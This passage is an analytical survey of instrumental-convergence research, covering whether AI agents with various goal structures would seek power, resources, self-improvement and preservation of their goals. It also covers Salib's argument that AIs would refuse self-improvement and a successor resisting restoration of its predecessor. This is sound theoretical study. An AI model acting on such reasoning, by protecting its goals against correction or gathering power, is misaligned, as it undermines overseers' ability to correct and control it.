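
Of the predicted tendencies, protecting the utility function depends most directly on a fixed terminal goal. The agent has to use its current goal to judge a future in which it has a different one, and Southan and colleagues deny that instrumental rationality requires this. The other tendencies need a goal that lasts, or a series of goals that the agent cares about in advance. For example, a robot whose goal changes every night could benefit from a full battery every day, but it has a reason to charge tonight only if it already values tomorrow's work.

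Omohundro also doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a system that feels nauseous whenever it changes its source code. Such a system might still build other agents to run the modified computations, or add a new layer of code and change only that. This argument also assumes a goal, because a system that gains nothing from improving has no reason to work around the restriction.

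### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one, which may use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of a separate score for the final state of each region:

$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

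The agent carries out the best feasible plan. It is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is constant.

They call a plan within one region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back whatever resources it borrows and also produces new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later repay it with a surplus. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove two main results about a region to which the agent is indifferent:

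1. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan extracts resources from the region.
2. If those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every best plan extracts resources from the region.

The second result also holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's state could make.

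Their toy example is a universe of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose region A has four bits set to 0, and the agent gets a point for each one that ends up as 1. Region B has four bits that the agent doesn't care about. If it leaves B alone, it has to destroy two of A's bits to flip the other two, and it scores 2 points. If it destroys all of B's bits, it can flip all of A's and score 4. It would spare B only if it valued leaving B untouched at 2 points or more.

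An agent with no goal is indifferent to every region. The first result still applies, but every plan, including doing nothing, is a best plan. The second result doesn't apply, because no outcome is better than any other. The model is therefore consistent with such an agent taking resources but doesn't predict that it will.

The model covers survival and self-improvement only crudely. A modeller can represent death as a state after which the agent's actions have no effect, and extra computing power as the ability to act more often. The agent in the model always finds the best plan, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a limited agent might not find the plans their theorems describe.

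### Decision rules other than maximising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that similar tendencies don't require a maximiser. In its main example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can get a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a maximiser survives in the other four.

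The result depends on a property called retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favours A, swapping the outcomes' utilities in a certain way makes it favour B. If $n$ different swaps do this and never produce the same assignment of utilities to outcomes twice, then the rule favours B under at least $n$ times as many assignments as it favours A. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2, because death's utility can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's.

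Turner and Tadepalli prove that seven decision rules have this kind of tendency, including maximising, minimising and satisficing. Their satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that reach its aspiration level. For Pac-Man, the results are:

| Aspiration level | Assignments that favour survival | Ties | Assignments that favour death | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
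| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli use a level of 3. They state that two thirds of the assignments then favour survival, but in their figures two of the six do and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds because no assignment favours death.

The average chance of survival is the same at every level because two of the three outcomes require survival. An agent that ignored utilities and picked an outcome at random would also survive two thirds of the time. The tendency therefore comes from the share of outcomes that require survival, and the agent need not value survival at all. But an indifferent agent that picked its first move, left or right, at random would die half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first agent to someone driving to a random destination and the second to someone turning the steering wheel at random.

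Simon's satisficer can take the first satisfactory option it finds, so its choice depends on the order of the search as well as on the utilities. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this rule. If the satisficer always considers the ghost first and its level is 3, it chooses death in four of the six assignments.

Turner and Tadepalli say that an agent seeks power when it moves to states with high average optimal value, meaning the value the best policy could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. An agent can usually reach many other states from these. If most outcomes were reachable only after self-improvement, counting reachable outcomes in the same way would favour self-improvement.

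They expect the tendency to grow with ability, because an agent that explores better can be easier to redirect. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward can't redirect it to the other rooms. This part of their argument is speculative. Counting the possible rewards also doesn't show which ones designers will choose, and none of their seven rules describes a homeostatic agent or one with unranked options.

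### Drawing the agent's desires at random

Gallow assumes that nobody knows what the agent wants, and models its desires as randomly drawn scores for possible worlds. Each world has the same expected score, high and low scores are equally likely, and the scores of different worlds are independent. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options with different expected consequences. If its only options are to improve itself or not, it is equally likely to choose either.

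Biases appear when there are more options or later choices. The figures below assume that every world's score comes from the same normal distribution.

- The agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another to either of two equally likely worlds, and another to any of four. The agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.
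- It often tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two outcomes, and changing its desires would settle that choice in advance. Keeping them gives it the better of two random scores, compared with one random score if it changes them, so it keeps them two thirds of the time.
- It tends to choose acts that lead to further choices. If it can take one prize now or wait and choose from nine others, it waits 90% of the time.

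Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. A bias towards further choices need not favour survival. In his example, the agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Since more plans begin with roulette than with staying safe, an agent that commits to a whole plan is likely to play.

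A critic of Gallow's draft objected that he compares whole plans, when the question is which action the agent takes first. Suppose three plans begin with an upgrade and one doesn't. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, the agent starts by upgrading 75% of the time, even though any one plan beats any other only half the time. Gallow agreed that an agent is biased towards an action that begins more plans, but said those plans may also leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger in the critic's example.

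His assumption that scores are independent also excludes many ordinary goals. If the parcel robot's score for sorting 80% of the parcels carries no information about its score for sorting 81%, getting better at sorting has no predictable benefit. An agent that values similar outcomes similarly would benefit more from better control.

Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing seems right, even if it is unrealistic to model an agent's desires as random, as he does. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it improved itself first. The same distinction follows from the acceptance rule.

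### What counts as power

Tarsney defines an agent's power by the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. He compares two situations, X and Y, in four ways:

| X gives more power than Y if | An agent with a random goal is |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | more likely to choose X than Y |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range that X offers | almost certain to choose X |
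| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more, once the observer relabels the outcomes | at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range, once the observer relabels the outcomes | more likely to choose X than Y |

These results assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The random draw treats all outcomes alike and rules out only complete indifference. Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change, so each agent has a fixed terminal goal, though the observer doesn't know what it is.

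Survival fits the first definition if an agent that stays alive can, by doing nothing, produce whatever would have happened after its destruction. It then has at least as many lotteries to choose from as it would if destroyed.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the rest equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth can get an outcome it likes with probability 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. For an agent that likes only one outcome, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

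He expects the theory to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive. In a world of many powerful rivals, the theory may predict little.

### Not knowing a goal and not having one

Gallow and Tarsney use random goals to represent an observer's ignorance. The predictions change if the agent doesn't know its own goal or doesn't have one.

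Suppose a robot can put a parcel only in bin A. An upgrade would let it use bin B or C as well, but would reduce its score by 0.1. The right bin scores 1 and the other two score 0, and each of the three is equally likely to be right.

| Situation | Score without the upgrade | Score with the upgrade | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knows the right bin but the observer doesn't | 1 if it is A, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | Upgrades with probability 2/3 |
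| The robot doesn't know and can't find out | 0.33 | 0.23 | Doesn't upgrade |
| The robot will find out after deciding whether to upgrade | 0.33 | 0.9 | Upgrades |
| The robot has no goal | No score | No score | Upgrades with probability 1/2 if it chooses at random |

The robot with no goal doesn't count the 0.1 as a loss, so a much larger number wouldn't change its choice either. A theorem about randomly drawn goals therefore doesn't automatically apply to an agent without a goal, even though the goal is unknown in both cases.

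### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI that does have a goal might refuse to improve itself. People usually fear a highly capable AI because it could have almost any goal, it would probably seek power, and giving it the right goal is difficult. Salib argues that the same reasons apply to an AI considering a more capable successor.

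Copying the goal may not help. If an AI's goal is to maximise the paper clips that it makes itself, its copy will want to maximise the clips that the copy makes, and the two will compete for materials. The AI could instead have its successor learn from the same reward signal, but learners often acquire goals that only resemble what the signal rewards. In an experiment Salib describes, an AI trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use. Similarly, an AI that learned to value bending metal into clips might produce a successor that values casting them.

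Salib considers three abilities an AI might acquire: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and giving a successor the intended goal. He expects the ability to recognise the risk to come first and the ability to control a successor's goal to come last. The AI would then stop improving itself at roughly human level until it could pass on its goals. He also thinks AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race, for example by showing one another their code.

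His argument adds to the acceptance rule the risk that the successor's goal is worthless. Judged by the agent's present goal, such a successor is no better than a permanently broken one. If we ignore the time the change takes, the agent should therefore again accept a rewrite that raises its earnings by 10% only if the risk is below 1 in 11. If the rewrite would double its earnings, it should accept any risk below 1 in 2. A backup offers less protection here than it does against a rewrite that simply fails, because a working successor with a different goal has a reason to prevent the agent's restoration.

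The argument is weaker if the agent's goal would have changed anyway. For example, the robot with a 1% chance per step of losing its goal earned 1 per step, and leaving itself alone was worth about 50 at $\gamma=0.99$. A successor that earned 1.1 per step and permanently kept the present goal would be worth 110. The robot should therefore accept a successor with up to a 54% chance of having the wrong goal. If the robot's own goal were stable, the limit would be about 9%.

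An agent with a higher-order objective can accept a successor with different goals, but has reason to refuse one with a different higher-order objective. An agent that is unsure of its goal has reason to protect the rule by which it learns what that goal is. A satisficer has reason to refuse a successor only if the successor might fall short of its aspiration level, and an indifferent agent has no reason to refuse any successor.

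Salib argues that in this last case, an agent with no awareness of goals has no dimension along which to improve itself, so removing the fear also removes the motive. That seems right for deliberate improvement by an indifferent agent. It doesn't apply to an agent with a higher-order objective, which can improve itself as measured by that objective while its goals change. Nor does it rule out improvement through selection, where an outside test determines which changes survive. Salib thinks selection would be less reliable than deliberate research, but selection may account for most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains.

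The best objection to Salib's wider argument is that some improvements needn't change the agent's goal. He accepts that faster hardware carries relatively little risk, though he thinks running much faster might change an agent's priorities. An AI that avoided retraining could still edit its tools and prompts, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, so his argument supports caution about certain kinds of self-improvement more than refusal of every kind.

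### Predictions for each kind of agent

In the table below, "proved" means that a theorem or short calculation gives the result under the stated assumption, "argued" means that the support is informal, and "unknown" means that existing results don't settle the question.

| Agent | Self-improvement | Goal preservation | Resource gathering | Turn into a maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Only by chance. Proved if every outcome has the same value and it breaks ties at random | No reason to stay indifferent. Proved if every outcome has the same value | Permitted but not required. Proved if every outcome has the same value | Eventually. Proved if it keeps choosing rewrites at random, some install a goal to maximise, and no others stop the process |
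| Unsure of its goal | Yes, if the change helps it learn its goal at a low enough cost. Proved if its evidence bears on the goal | Keeps its rule for weighing goals, but no particular goal. Proved if the rule is fixed and it foresees and chooses perfectly | Likely. Argued, assuming that resources help with most of the possible goals | Already maximises a weighted average. Proved if the rule for the weights is fixed |
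| Has a higher-order objective | Yes, if the change raises the objective by more than it costs. Proved if the agent maximises a fixed objective | Keeps the objective and lets its goals change. Proved if the objective is fixed and it foresees and chooses perfectly | Depends on the objective. Argued for empowerment, assuming that resources widen the agent's control over what it senses | Already one at the higher level. Proved if the objective is fixed and it always takes the best option |
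| Satisficer | Required only below its aspiration level. Proved if the level is fixed and improvement is the only way to reach it | Can adopt any goal if the results still reach the level. Proved if it has no other preference | At least as many goals favour it as oppose it, if it opens up more outcomes. Proved if it picks at random among satisfactory outcomes and the sets of outcomes have the required symmetry | Permitted but not required. Argued, assuming that a maximiser would reach the level |
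| Homeostatic | Changes itself when a variable leaves its limits, but not always for the better. Proved if it picks new settings blindly | Unknown if it can edit its own limits | Only as a reserve. Argued, assuming that it looks ahead to stay within its limits | Unknown if it picks new settings blindly. Already one if it maximises its chance of staying within limits, which is proved by definition |
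| Has unranked options | Yes, if the gain exceeds the cost at every permitted weight. Proved if it compares options this way; otherwise unknown | May keep its preference gaps but need not. Argued, assuming that it plans ahead | Yes, if resources give a net gain at every permitted weight. Proved if it compares options this way; otherwise unknown | Disputed. Argued both ways, depending on how far ahead it plans |
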